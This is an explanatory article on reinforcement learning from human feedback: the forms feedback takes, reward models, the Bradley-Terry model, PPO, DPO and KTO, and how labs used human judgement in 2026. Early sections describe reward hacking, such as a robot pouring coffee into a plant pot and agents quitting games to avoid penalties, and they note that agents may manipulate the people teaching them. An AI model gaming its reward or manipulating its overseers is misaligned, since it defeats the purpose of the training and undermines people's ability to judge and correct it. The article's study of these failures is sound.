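# Human feedback as a training signal in reinforcement learning: forms, timing and costs

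## What human feedback does in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of what it does. A person might score an answer, pick the better of two video clips of a robot, or press a button while a game character moves. Training then makes the behaviour that people rated well more likely. Companies use RLHF to turn language models, which start out only predicting the next piece of text, into assistants that follow instructions. Researchers have also used it to train robots and game-playing systems.

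In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a rule for awarding points, and the system learns by trial and error to collect more of them. Human feedback replaces that rule or supplements it where it falls short.

### The basic vocabulary

A robot might be trained to carry a full cup of coffee from a table to a sink. The robot is the *agent*, the thing that acts. Its situation (at the table, cup in hand) is the *state*. Here it has two possible *actions*, walking fast and walking slowly. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose between them, usually a neural network that assigns each action a probability. Early in training, the robot might walk fast half the time and slowly half the time.

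A *reward* is a number that says how good an action or outcome was. Suppose the designer awards 10 points when the cup reaches the sink with no coffee on the floor, and deducts 1 point for every second of walking. The *return* is the total reward over the whole trip. A slow walk takes four seconds and never spills, so its return is 10 − 4 = 6. A fast walk takes two seconds but spills half the time, which makes its return either 8 or −2, and 3 on average. (Many systems also multiply later rewards by a discount factor between 0 and 1, so that distant rewards count for less. On a trip this short it hardly matters.)

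*Value* is the return that the agent can expect on average. For the robot at the table, with its fifty-fifty policy, that is halfway between 3 and 6, or 4.5. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, separate this state value, V(s), from the action value, Q(s, a), which is the expected return from taking one particular action now and following the policy afterwards. The *advantage* of an action is the difference between the two:

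A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Walking slowly has an advantage of 6 − 4.5 = +1.5, and walking fast has an advantage of −1.5. Many training methods make actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. The advantage depends on the current policy. Once the robot walks slowly every time, the value of standing at the table rises to 6, and the advantage of walking slowly falls to zero, even though the walk is as good as before.

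The same terms apply to language models. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the policy is the model. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside the network that determine how probable each token is.

### Why ask a person

The robot's reward rule has a flaw. If the robot tips its coffee into the nearest plant pot and then hurries across the kitchen with an empty cup, it leaves nothing on the floor and earns 8 points, two more than it would for carrying the coffee across slowly. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) mentions real cases, including agents that collected intermediate rewards without ever reaching the goal and agents that quit a game early to avoid losing points.

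The designer could add a rule about plant pots, and then another about the dog's bowl. Designers also add intermediate points, known as reward shaping, to help an agent that succeeds too rarely to learn. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that this often makes the problem worse, because the extra points go to things that usually accompany success but have no value in themselves.

A person watching the plant-pot trick would object at once, even without having foreseen it. Human feedback is useful because people can often recognise good behaviour that they could not define in advance. Some tasks do not need it, because a computer can check the result, such as whether a program passes its tests or a sum is correct. A reward from such a check is called a *verifiable reward*. But nobody has a formula for judging whether a summary is fair or a condolence letter is kind.

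Kaufmann and colleagues describe a continuing debate over how far human feedback solves the problem, since an agent may learn to exploit errors in human judgement or to manipulate the teacher into giving feedback that is easier to satisfy. In the kitchen example, the trick would earn some praise if the camera angle hid the plant.

### From a click to a changed weight

Suppose the robot makes two trips, one using the plant-pot trick and one walking slowly. A person watches clips of both and chooses the slow walk. This judgement that one attempt is better than another is called a *preference comparison*. Engineers can use it to train the policy in two ways.

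The first uses a learned reward. The software stores the two clips and the click. A second neural network, the *reward model*, gives each clip a score. Early on, it might give the trick 1.0 and the slow walk 0.4, meaning it predicts that people prefer the trick. But the person chose the slow walk, so the training procedure adjusts the reward model's weights slightly to raise the slow walk's score and lower the trick's. After many comparisons of different clips, the scores match people's choices fairly well.

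The policy changes only after that. The robot makes new trips with nobody watching, and the reward model scores each one. An optimiser, the program that adjusts the weights, compares each score with the policy's average score to estimate the advantage. If a slow walk scores above the average, the optimiser moves each of the policy's weights slightly in the direction that makes slow walking more likely, perhaps raising its probability from 50% to 51%. Then the loop runs again. For language models, it often runs for thousands or millions of batches, according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF.

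The second way uses the same click to change the agent's behavior directly, without a reward model. The training procedure raises the probability of the actions in the preferred clip and lowers the probability of those in the other. Kaufmann and colleagues write that researchers almost never did this for a long time, and that interest returned mainly with the fine-tuning of language models. In a live version, a trainer presses a "good" or "bad" button just after an action, and the update uses the press as an estimate of that action's advantage. COACH, a method from 2017, works this way.

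A reward model lets a few clicks shape behaviour on trips that no person watched, and engineers can test it separately before they train anything on its scores. But it can also be wrong, and a policy trained to score well will tend to drift towards whatever the reward model overrates, much as the robot drifted towards the plant pot. The direct method has fewer parts that can go wrong, though each click bears directly only on the two clips that the person saw.

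### Judging, showing and explaining

Writers use "feedback" loosely for several different acts. One is *evaluation*, in which a person judges the learner's own attempt by giving a score, pressing a button or choosing between clips. The person needs to recognise good work but doesn't have to be able to do it. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a sports coach, who typically cannot perform at the athlete's level but whose comments still help. However, an evaluation carries little information. If a person chooses the clip of the slow walk, the robot cannot learn from that click which moment of the trip decided the choice, or what a better trip than either would look like.

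In *demonstration*, the person does the task and the learner imitates. The simplest method, behavioural cloning, trains the policy to predict what the demonstrator did in each state. Zhang and colleagues describe a small drone that learned to fly down a forest trail from pictures taken by cameras on a hiker, each labelled with the direction the hiker walked. A demonstration supplies the right action at every step, but only for the states the demonstrator visited. A learner that makes a small error soon reaches states the demonstrator never visited, and its errors then accumulate.

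Kaufmann and colleagues describe further limits of learning from demonstrations. Somebody has to be able to do the task well, and the learner struggles to outdo that person. People also often fail to demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine. For example, someone who spills coffee on the way to the sink may still want a robot to be careful. In inverse reinforcement learning, researchers try to infer from demonstrations the reward that the person seems to be pursuing, but demonstrations alone are generally not enough to identify it.

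*Explanation* means telling the learner what is wrong. "You emptied the cup into the plant; the coffee has to go down the sink" identifies the fault, gives the remedy and, if the learner understands it, also rules out pouring the coffee into the dog's bowl. The speaker doesn't need to be able to do the task. However, some part of the system has to interpret the sentence before any weight can change, because the learner can't maximise it like a number or copy it like an action. This was a severe obstacle before capable language models existed.

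Demonstration, correction and evaluation overlap in practice. In DAgger, a remedy for compounding errors, the demonstrator supplies the right action in states the learner has reached, so the demonstration becomes a response to the learner's behaviour. A teacher who talks a learner through several attempts may praise one, correct the next and then demonstrate the task, all in one conversation.

### From reward buttons to language models

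The earliest systems learned from human feedback while acting. In 2001, Charles Isbell and colleagues reported on Cobot, a software agent in a text-based online world whose users could reward or punish it. In 2009, Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced TAMER, which trains an agent on reward signals from a person watching it. Two research groups independently proposed learning from comparisons in 2011. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues combined comparisons of short video clips with deep neural networks to train simulated robots and Atari players. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020) applied the method to text, and the resulting models wrote better summaries than models ten times larger that had only supervised training. InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following model of 2022, established what Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, calls the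 canonical three steps: fine-tune on human demonstrations, train a reward model on human comparisons, then run reinforcement learning against that reward model.

### Where human feedback stands in 2026

Human judgements are now one of several sources of training signal. Lambert's lecture, from December 2026, divides post-training (the work done on a language model after its initial training on text) into supervised fine-tuning, RLHF-style preference training, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Lambert dates the present era of reinforcement learning from R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Reinforcement learning has since grown relative to initial training, from about 5% as many GPU-hours for R1 to more than 170% for Beam, which the company Reflection released in October 2026. Beam's reinforcement learning run included over 100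 million attempts at tasks.

Judging 100 million attempts by hand, at ten seconds each, would take one person about 140 working years. At this scale the reward has to come from software, which can be an automatic check, a reward model, or another language model acting as judge (known as *AI feedback*). People's judgements can still matter a great deal, but software has to extend them to far more attempts than people could review. Some developers train several specialist models and then train a single final model to imitate them, so a human comparison used to train one specialist influences the final model indirectly.

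Lambert also shows estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis of how Anthropic and OpenAI together use their computing power. The share for post-training and reinforcement learning rises from 5% in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026, while the share for initial training falls from 67% to 7%. These figures don't show whether the use of human feedback grew or shrank, because a comparison takes a person's time but almost no computing, and one set of comparisons can steer a very large training run.

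Anthropic and OpenAI both report that people still contribute to training. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic wrote that it engages workers through data platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". It also wrote that post-training aims to produce an assistant whose behaviour fits the values in Claude's constitution, the company's document on how its models should behave. Anthropic released a system card for the successor models two months later. In a review of that card, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) found no meaningful differences in the summary of training. In the system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI states that its reasoning models learn to reason through reinforcement learning. It also lists among its data sources information that "our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate",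 which could cover comparisons, demonstrations, written criticism or ordinary documents.

Neither company discloses in its description how many human judgements it collects, what share of the training signal comes from people rather than automatic checks and AI judges, or whether human comparisons train a reward model, the policy directly, or both. OpenAI had used the same wording about users and trainers for its earlier models o3 and o4-mini, and Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gave a score of 0 for disclosure of how the company acquires data. European disclosure rules do not obviously help. The public summary OpenAI filed for GPT-5.5 uses a form on which companies report the size of the training data as a range for each modality, such as text or images, and such a range would not show how much of the text was human judgement.

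Public knowledge of how human feedback works therefore rests largely on academic experiments, open models and the laboratories' older papers. These sources also leave gaps. In a November talk at Cornell University, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026) said that the open literature on post-training has had "a lot of empty space" for years.

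## Choosing the kind of judgement to ask for

Comparisons are so common in training language models that many people use "RLHF" to mean learning from comparisons alone. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, consider this too narrow. They surveyed 141 papers and found feedback in the form of ratings, spoken corrections, pushes on a robot's arm, facial expressions and brain signals. They classify this feedback by nine properties, which largely overlap with the six that Kaufmann and colleagues use.

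Two of these properties have the most effect on what a form of feedback demands of people. The first is whether a person only has to watch or has to produce something, which takes more skill. The second is whether a person judges each attempt by itself, which requires a steady standard, or compares it with another attempt, which serves as the standard.

### Judging a finished attempt

A *thumbs up or down* requires the least from the person, who watches one attempt and reports whether it was good. But people tend to judge an agent against what they expected of it, so a robot that spills a third of the coffee may get a thumbs up in its first week and a thumbs down in its third week for the same spill. Optional buttons, like those under a chatbot's answers, add another distortion. Metz and colleagues point out that when people click without being asked, the response is usually very good or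 very bad. A missing click might mean the person was satisfied or had no opinion.

A *rating*, say from one to five, records how good or bad an attempt is. It also lets a person report that everything so far has been poor, which *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2024) notes is impossible when choosing between two clips. But a rater has to apply the five levels consistently over hundreds of attempts, and their standards drift as they tire. If there are several raters, they also have to mean the same thing by a four.

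In a *comparison*, the person judges one attempt against another, and Kaufmann and colleagues report less bias and inconsistency than with ratings. But the person has to watch two attempts to give one answer, and when the two are similar, answers take longer and are less reliable. A comparison also leaves out the reason for the choice. If the person prefers slow walks and those all happen to be filmed in the morning, the reward model may learn to favour morning light. Some interfaces add an "about the same" button or a slider for how much better one attempt is. Bıyık reports in *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback* that the button made learning more efficient and the task easier for users.

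A *ranking* puts several attempts in order. The person only has to read and understand the prompt once to judge four answers to it. Ranking is harder than comparing two answers, though, and adjacent answers in the middle of a long list are often so close that their order is partly chance. The choice of candidates also matters. Kaufmann and colleagues describe an experiment in which picking the best of a system's own top five was much more informative than picking the best of a random set.

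### Supplying something better

In a *demonstration*, the person does the whole task, and the learner copies that person's habits along with the skill. A *correction* is less work because the person changes only the part of the learner's attempt that is wrong, for instance by rewriting one cold sentence in a condolence letter. This shows the learner where the fault is and what should replace it, and the person only needs to know a better version of that part.

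The typical error with corrections is to treat the corrected text as an example to imitate. People fix the worst fault and leave the rest, so a corrected letter is better than the original but still not good, and training on it as an example will teach the remaining faults too. A more cautious method treats the edit as a comparison in which the person preferred the new version to the original.

When a person corrects a robot after a finished attempt, the software has both the original movement and the corrected one. But if the person grabs the robot's arm halfway through, the software has to estimate how the original movement would have ended.

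### Stopping, commenting and giving up

Pressing *stop* only requires a person to recognise trouble. It marks the robot's current course as bad, but it doesn't identify the fault or suggest an alternative. People also press late, after the action that caused the problem. Because stops are rare and carry little information, Kaufmann and colleagues class them as a supplement to other feedback, insufficient on their own for learning a reward.

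A *written comment* can give far more information than a click, but putting an objection into words is harder than having one. The most common problem is ambiguity. "Too long" might apply to this letter or to every letter, and the excess might be a line or a page.

*Implicit signs*, such as a frown, a glance or giving up, take no extra effort from people because they arise from something they are already doing. They are also the hardest to interpret. A user who abandons a chatbot conversation may be fed up, or may have got the answer straight away. Kaufmann and colleagues describe one research team that dealt with this by first giving people an incentive to want a known outcome. The team could then learn which facial reactions went with good and bad results before using reactions as a training signal.

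### One formula for every form

These forms look too different to combine. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, found a common description. Whatever people do, they choose it from a set of options, and they tend to choose options that lead to behaviour they value. The probability of choosing option c is proportional to exp(β · r(c)), or in full:

P(c) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′))

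Here r(c) is the reward the person assigns to the behaviour that option c stands for. The sum runs over every available option c′. The number β (beta) measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the choice is random, and when β is large the person almost always picks the best option.

If researchers know only how far a person's choices fall short of the best option on average, many probability rules fit. The exponential rule is justified because it adds the fewest further assumptions. A larger average shortfall corresponds to a smaller β.

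For a comparison, the options are the two clips. Suppose the person values the slow walk at 6 and the plant-pot trick at 4. With β = 1, the probability of choosing the slow walk is exp(6) / (exp(6) + exp(4)), or 88%. With β = 0.5, it falls to 73%. With two options, the formula is the Bradley-Terry model, the usual basis for training reward models. Training runs the calculation backwards, starting from the person's click and searching for rewards that would have made it likely.

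A stop takes more interpretation, because the person never sees a list of options. Jeon and colleagues supply a list of two, pressing the button and doing nothing. Pressing it stands for everything the robot did up to that moment, followed by standing still. Doing nothing stands for whatever the robot was about to do. Suppose the robot is tilting the cup over the plant. Standing still with a tilted cup is worth 0 to the person, and a soaked plant is worth −3. With β = 1, the person presses stop with probability exp(0) / (exp(0) + exp(−3)), or 95%. A press is therefore good evidence that the person prefers standing still to the robot's plan, and the robot can use this the next time it passes a plant.

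The same reasoning explains other forms of feedback. A thumbs down is interpreted as a choice of the behaviour the person had expected over the behaviour that took place, which accounts for the shifting standard. For language, Jeon and colleagues use the instruction "Do not go into the water". A robot that never moves obeys it perfectly, but a person who wanted the robot to keep still could have said so. A robot that takes into account what the person could have said instead will walk round the water.

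Because every form of feedback now yields a probability, engineers can multiply the probabilities and learn one reward from a demonstration, forty comparisons and a stop. Multiplying assumes that the judgements are independent once the reward is fixed, but judgements made by one person in one afternoon may not be independent.

The formula's weak point is that it requires knowing which options the person had. In a comparison, the options are shown on the screen, but for a stop the designer has to guess them, and a wrong guess leads to wrong conclusions. For example, if the person had left the kitchen, they did not choose to stay silent, and software that counts their silence as approval will learn that watering plants with coffee is acceptable.

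### How much an answer can carry

Information theory gives each form a ceiling. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. With N equally likely answers the figure is log₂ N bits. A thumb or a comparison therefore carries at most 1 bit, and a five-point rating at most log₂ 5 = 2.3. Four answers can stand in 4! = 24 orders, so ranking them carries up to log₂ 24 = 4.6 bits. Ranking nine carries up to 18.5. (A ranking of four settles six pairs, but it isn't worth 6 bits, because some pairs follow from others: if A beats B and B beats C, nobody needs to ask about A and C.)

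Real answers carry less information than these maximums, first because people don't use all the options equally. If raters give 80% of attempts a four and spread the rest evenly over the other levels, a five-point rating carries at most 1.1 bits.

Errors further reduce the information a judgement carries. Simulations of human feedback have often assumed that people get 10% of comparisons wrong. At that rate a comparison carries 0.53 bits, and at 25% it carries 0.19. Long rankings lose the most information, since they contain the most items that are hard to tell apart. If a person can reliably sort nine letters into three good, three middling and three bad, but orders the letters within each group at random, the ranking carries 10.7 bits instead of 18.5.

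By this measure, demonstrations seem to carry a lot of information. A robot that picks one of four moves at each of 50 steps has 4⁵⁰ possible routes, so demonstrating one can convey up to 100 bits. Much of that describes details the demonstrator didn't care about, such as which foot went first. A better measure is how much an answer narrows down the person's reward, and Jeon and colleagues propose choosing each question to maximise it. They tested this in eight small grid worlds with a simulated person who never made mistakes. Demonstrations worked best early on, when the learner knew almost nothing, and comparisons worked better later, for fine-tuning. Using both gave more accurate rewards than demonstrations alone and needed fewer questions than comparisons alone. However, the experiment counted questions rather than time, and a real person takes far longer to give a demonstration than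 to click on the better of two options.

### Experiments that compare the forms

White and colleagues tested ratings against comparisons by having 20 volunteers each train a simulated creature to run, swim or do a backflip. The volunteers spent 30 minutes giving ratings and 30 minutes giving comparisons, in random order, on clips one to two seconds long. They averaged 14.03 ratings a minute and 8.7 comparisons a minute. They found comparing more demanding and frustrating, but were evenly split on which method they preferred.

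The ratings in this study had only two levels, good and bad, so they were equivalent to a thumbs up or down, and each rating or comparison could carry at most 1 bit. Measured by clips judged, comparisons were faster, since 8.7 comparisons cover 17.4 clips. Ratings did at least as well as comparisons at training creatures to run and swim, but this evidence is weaker than the evidence about speed because only seven people took part in each task. Ratings lead more consistently when the researchers average only the three most successful volunteers in each task.

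White and colleagues tested how many levels a rating scale should have. One of them rated the running task with every scale from two levels to eight, three times each. Scales of three to seven levels trained better runners than scales of two or eight. With simulated raters, more levels improved the performance of a walking creature but worsened that of a four-legged one. The researchers suspect that the artificial boundaries between levels caused the four-legged creature's worse performance.

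In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) covered more forms of feedback, all generated by software simulating people: ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions, and preferences between descriptions. The ten tasks were also simulated, and mostly involved walking and driving. The team trained a reward model on 10,000 items of each form, then trained an agent on each reward model. Other forms matched or beat comparisons across the tasks. Descriptions generally did best, though demonstrations did best at swimming. When the researchers added errors to the feedback, the rewards learned from ratings and comparisons moved further from the true reward than those learned from descriptions.

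This is good evidence that comparisons are not inherently better data than other forms of feedback, but much weaker evidence about what to ask people for. A "description" here was the average true reward of a cluster of similar moments, which no human could supply. Giving every form of feedback 10,000 items also ignores the extra work a demonstration takes compared with a click.

The experiment also showed that how closely a learned reward tracks the true reward can be a poor guide to how well the agent will perform. The agent performed badly on one task where the two rewards matched closely, and came close to expert level on another where they matched poorly. Averaging the reward models from all six forms of feedback did as well as the best single form on one task, but no better than average on another.

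Simulated people may also judge differently from real ones. In *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) built a platform that collects five forms of feedback and hired about 100 crowd workers. Their large experiments used only comparisons, so they don't show which form is best, but they do compare human answers with scripted ones. In three simulated driving tasks, agents trained on the workers' comparisons succeeded 71% of the time on average, while agents trained on comparisons that a script derived from the task's official reward succeeded 63% of the time. About three quarters of the difference came from one task, a left turn across traffic. In simulated walking, the two kinds of label gave similar results when used with the most reliable training algorithm. A ranking of forms based on scripted answers could therefore change once people give the answers, and by more for some tasks than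 others.

Bıyık reports a method that learned people's preferences from written comments almost twice as fast, in clock time, as from comparisons. Users had to watch only one attempt before commenting, and what they chose to comment on was also informative. Kaufmann and colleagues cite another experiment in which language taught complex concepts better than demonstrations did.

None of these experiments tested every form of feedback with real people on the same task, so the recommendations below are based only partly on measured results and partly on reasoning about how each form works.

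| Situation | Form to try first | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| People can recognise good work but can't produce it | Comparison, with an "about the same" option | The winner may still be bad |
| The team needs to know whether any attempt is good enough | Rating with three to seven levels | Standards drift over time and between raters |
| Several answers share one long prompt | Ranking of about four | Close calls in the middle are partly chance |
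| The learner is a beginner and somebody can do the task | Demonstration, followed by comparisons | The learner copies the demonstrator's habits |
| An attempt is mostly right, with a local fault | Correction or edit | Uncorrected faults pass for approved ones |
| A live agent could do damage | Stop button, alongside another form | Silence may not mean approval |
| The fault is easier to explain than to show | Written comment | The learner applies it too widely or too narrowly |
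| Users are busy and nobody can question them | Optional thumbs and implicit signs | Clicks mostly record strong reactions, and other signs are ambiguous |

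## Turning judgements into a reward and a trained model

The usual way to train a language model on comparisons is to fit a reward model to people's choices, then use that model's scores as the reward for training the policy. Direct methods skip the reward model but derive from the same mathematics.

### From choices to scores

The first stage rests on the Bradley-Terry model, the two-option case of the choice formula in the previous section. Engineers usually write it in terms of the gap between two scores:

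P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a large positive gap gives nearly 100%. For text, the reward model r is usually a copy of a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number.

Suppose the reward model scores condolence letter A at 1.2 and letter B at 0.4. The gap is 0.8, so the predicted probability that a person chooses A is 0.69. The *loss*, the number that training is meant to reduce, is −ln of the predicted probability of the person's actual choice. It is −ln 0.69 = 0.37 if the person chooses A and −ln 0.31 = 1.17 if they choose B.

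A surprising choice changes the reward model more than an expected one, because the gradient of the loss, which determines the size of the correction, is larger. If the model predicts a 0.69 probability that the person will choose A and they do, training raises A's score and lowers B's in proportion to 1 − 0.69 = 0.31. If they choose B instead, the scores move in the opposite directions, in proportion to 0.69.

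If every person chose A, training would keep widening the gap. If 70% choose A and 30% choose B, the gap settles at ln(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.85. The gap therefore reflects how consistently people choose A, not how much better A is. Two letters that differ by one misspelt word could end up with a large gap, because almost everybody would choose the one without the mistake.

The model's predictions depend only on the differences between scores. Adding 100 to every score leaves every prediction unchanged, so a score of zero has no meaning of its own. The model also can't represent circular preferences, where people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert warns that real preferences can be circular when the choices are complex, that they drift during and after labelling, and that they have many dimensions, which a reward model reduces to one number.

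### Improving the policy without letting it drift

In the second stage, the policy π writes an answer y to each prompt x, and training looks for the policy that maximises

average reward r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is the *reference model*, usually a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage. The *KL divergence* measures how far the policy has moved from it. It is the average of ln(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the answers that the policy writes, and it is zero when the two models are identical. The number β sets the price of moving away. (It has nothing to do with the β in the previous section, which measured how reliably a person chooses.)

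Suppose the reference model writes only the two letters above, A 20% of the time and B 80% of the time. With β = 0.5, three possible policies compare like this:

| Chance of writing A | Average reward | KL divergence | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (no change) | 0.56 | 0 | 0.56 |
| 55% | 0.84 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| 100% | 1.20 | 1.61 | 0.40 |

The best policy writes A about 55% of the time. That figure rises to 99.9% at β = 0.1 and falls to 36% at β = 1.

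The penalty is there because the reward model is a guess, although in this small example it seems only to get in the way of the better letter. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, explain that the penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. Further away, a high score is more likely to be a mistake. The penalty also preserves variety, since without it the policy could settle on a single high-scoring answer to each prompt.

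Engineers usually use proximal policy optimisation (PPO) for this stage, a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much the policy can change in one step. The software subtracts the penalty from each answer's score before PPO estimates the advantage.

### Training the policy directly on comparisons

Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the reward model could drop out of the calculation. Their method, *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), starts from a known result: the policy that maximises the objective above is

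π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

In words, the best policy takes the reference model's probabilities and multiplies each one by a factor that grows with the reward. Z(x) is the sum of these products over every possible answer, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. With two letters Z is easy to compute, and the formula gives the 55% in the table. With real text, nobody can add up all the possible answers. But taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

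r(x, y) = β ln(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β ln Z(x)

Bradley-Terry uses only the gap between two answers to the same prompt. Z(x) is the same for both, so it cancels. Putting the policy in training, π, in place of the ideal one gives a loss that contains no reward model, here for a person who chose A:

loss = −ln σ( β ln[π(A|x) / π_ref(A|x)] − β ln[π(B|x) / π_ref(B|x)] )

Comparing the best policy's probabilities with the reference model's recovers the difference in reward between the two letters. The best policy raised the probability of A from 20% to 55.3% and lowered that of B from 80% to 44.7%. Half the difference between ln(55.3 / 20) and ln(44.7 / 80) is 0.80, which is the gap between the two original scores.

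DPO training raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. It gives more weight to pairs that the policy currently has in the wrong order. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model could degenerate. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries of Reddit posts beat human-written ones 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO's. People preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. The largest models in these experiments had six billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

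### Learning from a single thumb

DPO needs pairs of answers, but many products collect only a thumbs up or down on one answer. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a loss for that case. The name stands for Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, after the psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people judge gains and losses from a reference point.

KTO uses the same ratio as DPO, r = ln(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), for the one answer that the person judged. In place of a second answer it uses a baseline z₀, which is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model:

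- after a thumbs up, loss = λ_up · (1 − σ(β(r − z₀)))
- after a thumbs down, loss = λ_down · (1 − σ(β(z₀ − r)))

At the start of training, r and z₀ are both zero, so with both weights λ set to 1, a thumbs up on letter A gives a loss of 0.50. Under the 55% policy, r is 1.02 and z₀ is 0.30, and with β = 0.5 the loss falls to 0.41. The baseline z₀ discourages the policy from making an approved answer more likely by shifting all its behaviour, because z₀ then rises too and cancels much of the gain.

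Computing z₀ exactly would require generating a lot of new text, so the software estimates it by pairing each prompt in a batch with an answer to a different prompt and averaging the log ratios. The weights compensate for unbalanced data. If there is one thumbs up for every ten thumbs down, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend counting each thumbs up 10 to 15 times as heavily as each thumbs down.

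The researchers found that KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. In one case, replacing DPO with KTO raised a model's score on school maths problems from 40% to 53.5%. KTO also beat DPO on a seven-billion-parameter model after the researchers discarded 90% of the approved answers.

The researchers made their good and bad labels by splitting existing comparisons, calling each winner good and each loser bad. They did not test ratings from the optional thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in a chat product, so these results are weaker evidence about such ratings than they seem. In the strictest test, which kept only one answer per prompt, KTO's answers beat the reference answers 63% of the time, against 60% for DPO's. The margin of error is almost four points on each figure, so this is closer to a tie than a win, though KTO used 72% less data.

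In KTO, an answer whose ratio is already extreme also has almost no effect on training. This protects the model from mislabelled examples, but it can also keep the model from learning from difficult but correct ones. *MR-Align* (2025) builds on KTO to make reasoning models more factual, but Lambert lists single-bit labels among the alternatives to comparisons that are not widely used in practice.

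### What a separate reward model is worth

The main reasons for dropping the reward model are practical. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes DPO as much simpler to implement and more stable to train. PPO must generate new text throughout training, which is slow, and it usually needs a value network as well as a reward model. DPO needs only the policy, the frozen reference model and a dataset of comparisons.

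In theory, DPO and the two-stage method should produce the same policy, because DPO's loss is derived from the same objective. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) shows when they differ. With unlimited data and networks that can represent both the true reward and the best policy, the two methods perform equally well. If the policy network is too limited, the two-stage method does at least as well as DPO and sometimes better, because it finds the best policy that the network can represent. If the reward model is too limited, DPO has the advantage, because it learns directly from people's choices instead of relying on a flawed reward model. If both are too limited, either method can perform better.

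The two-stage method also has an advantage when data is limited, as it is in real projects. A reward model only has to score a finished answer, while a DPO policy has to get the probability of every token right. The right probability for the first word of a letter, for example, depends on how the reference model would probably finish the letter, so a simple reward can become a complicated target. Shi and colleagues showed this with a two-word task that has d features, of which only k affect the reward. After n comparisons, the reward model's error is of order (k log d) / n and DPO's is of order d / n, so the reward model needs far fewer comparisons when k is much smaller than d.

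They tested the theory on GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter model from 2019, using an existing harmlessness scorer as the true reward. The two-stage method did better when they froze half of the policy's layers and supplied a perfect reward model, while DPO did better when they weakened the reward model and left the policy unrestricted. In a separate test with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, an ordinary reward model learned people's choices better than DPO did as the data became scarcer.

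GPT-2 Large is a small model, but Shi and colleagues cite larger experiments that fit the pattern, including one on the Tulu 2 models in which the two-stage method beat DPO when it had a good reward model. They also suggest that DPO beat PPO in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments because the reward model there was weak. That can't be the whole explanation, because DPO also beat a version of PPO that received the true reward in a test on writing positive film reviews. PPO must have been maximising that reward poorly.

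Ordinary DPO also learns only from the answers in its dataset, while a reward model can score new ones. Collecting fresh comparisons during training narrows this difference, but Shi and colleagues prove that it can't always make up for a policy network that is too limited.

Some faults blamed on DPO come from the objective it shares with the two-stage method. Ethayarajh and colleagues show that a DPO policy can favour an answer that only a minority of people prefer. In the condolence letter example, the best policy at β = 1 writes A only 36% of the time, although 69% of people prefer it, because the reference model heavily favoured B. A two-stage policy that maximised the same objective would also write A 36% of the time.

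DPO is the sensible first choice for a team with a fixed set of comparisons and little engineering time. A reward model is more likely to be worth the extra work when labels are scarce, when the team has many unlabelled prompts, or when its engineers can check that the scores are accurate.

### Where the procedure came from

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that the two-stage idea could work with deep neural networks. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of a task, then watched pairs of clips one to two seconds long and chose the better one. They could also mark a tie or say that they couldn't compare the two. Each answer took three to five seconds on average. Meanwhile the agent kept practising, and the software kept refitting the reward model to the growing set of choices.

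The reward model scored each moment of a clip, and the software added up the scores before applying Bradley-Terry. The team trained three reward models on different samples of the choices and averaged their scores. It sent people the pairs on which the three models' predictions differed most, though in some tasks this worked worse than picking pairs at random. The team also assumed that people click at random 10% of the time, so that one careless answer couldn't distort the scores too much.

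On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained on 700 human comparisons per task nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. Seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons per game, the agents learned a good deal in most games but never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, agents trained on human feedback did better than agents trained on the game's score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking a car while the score counted only cars passed.

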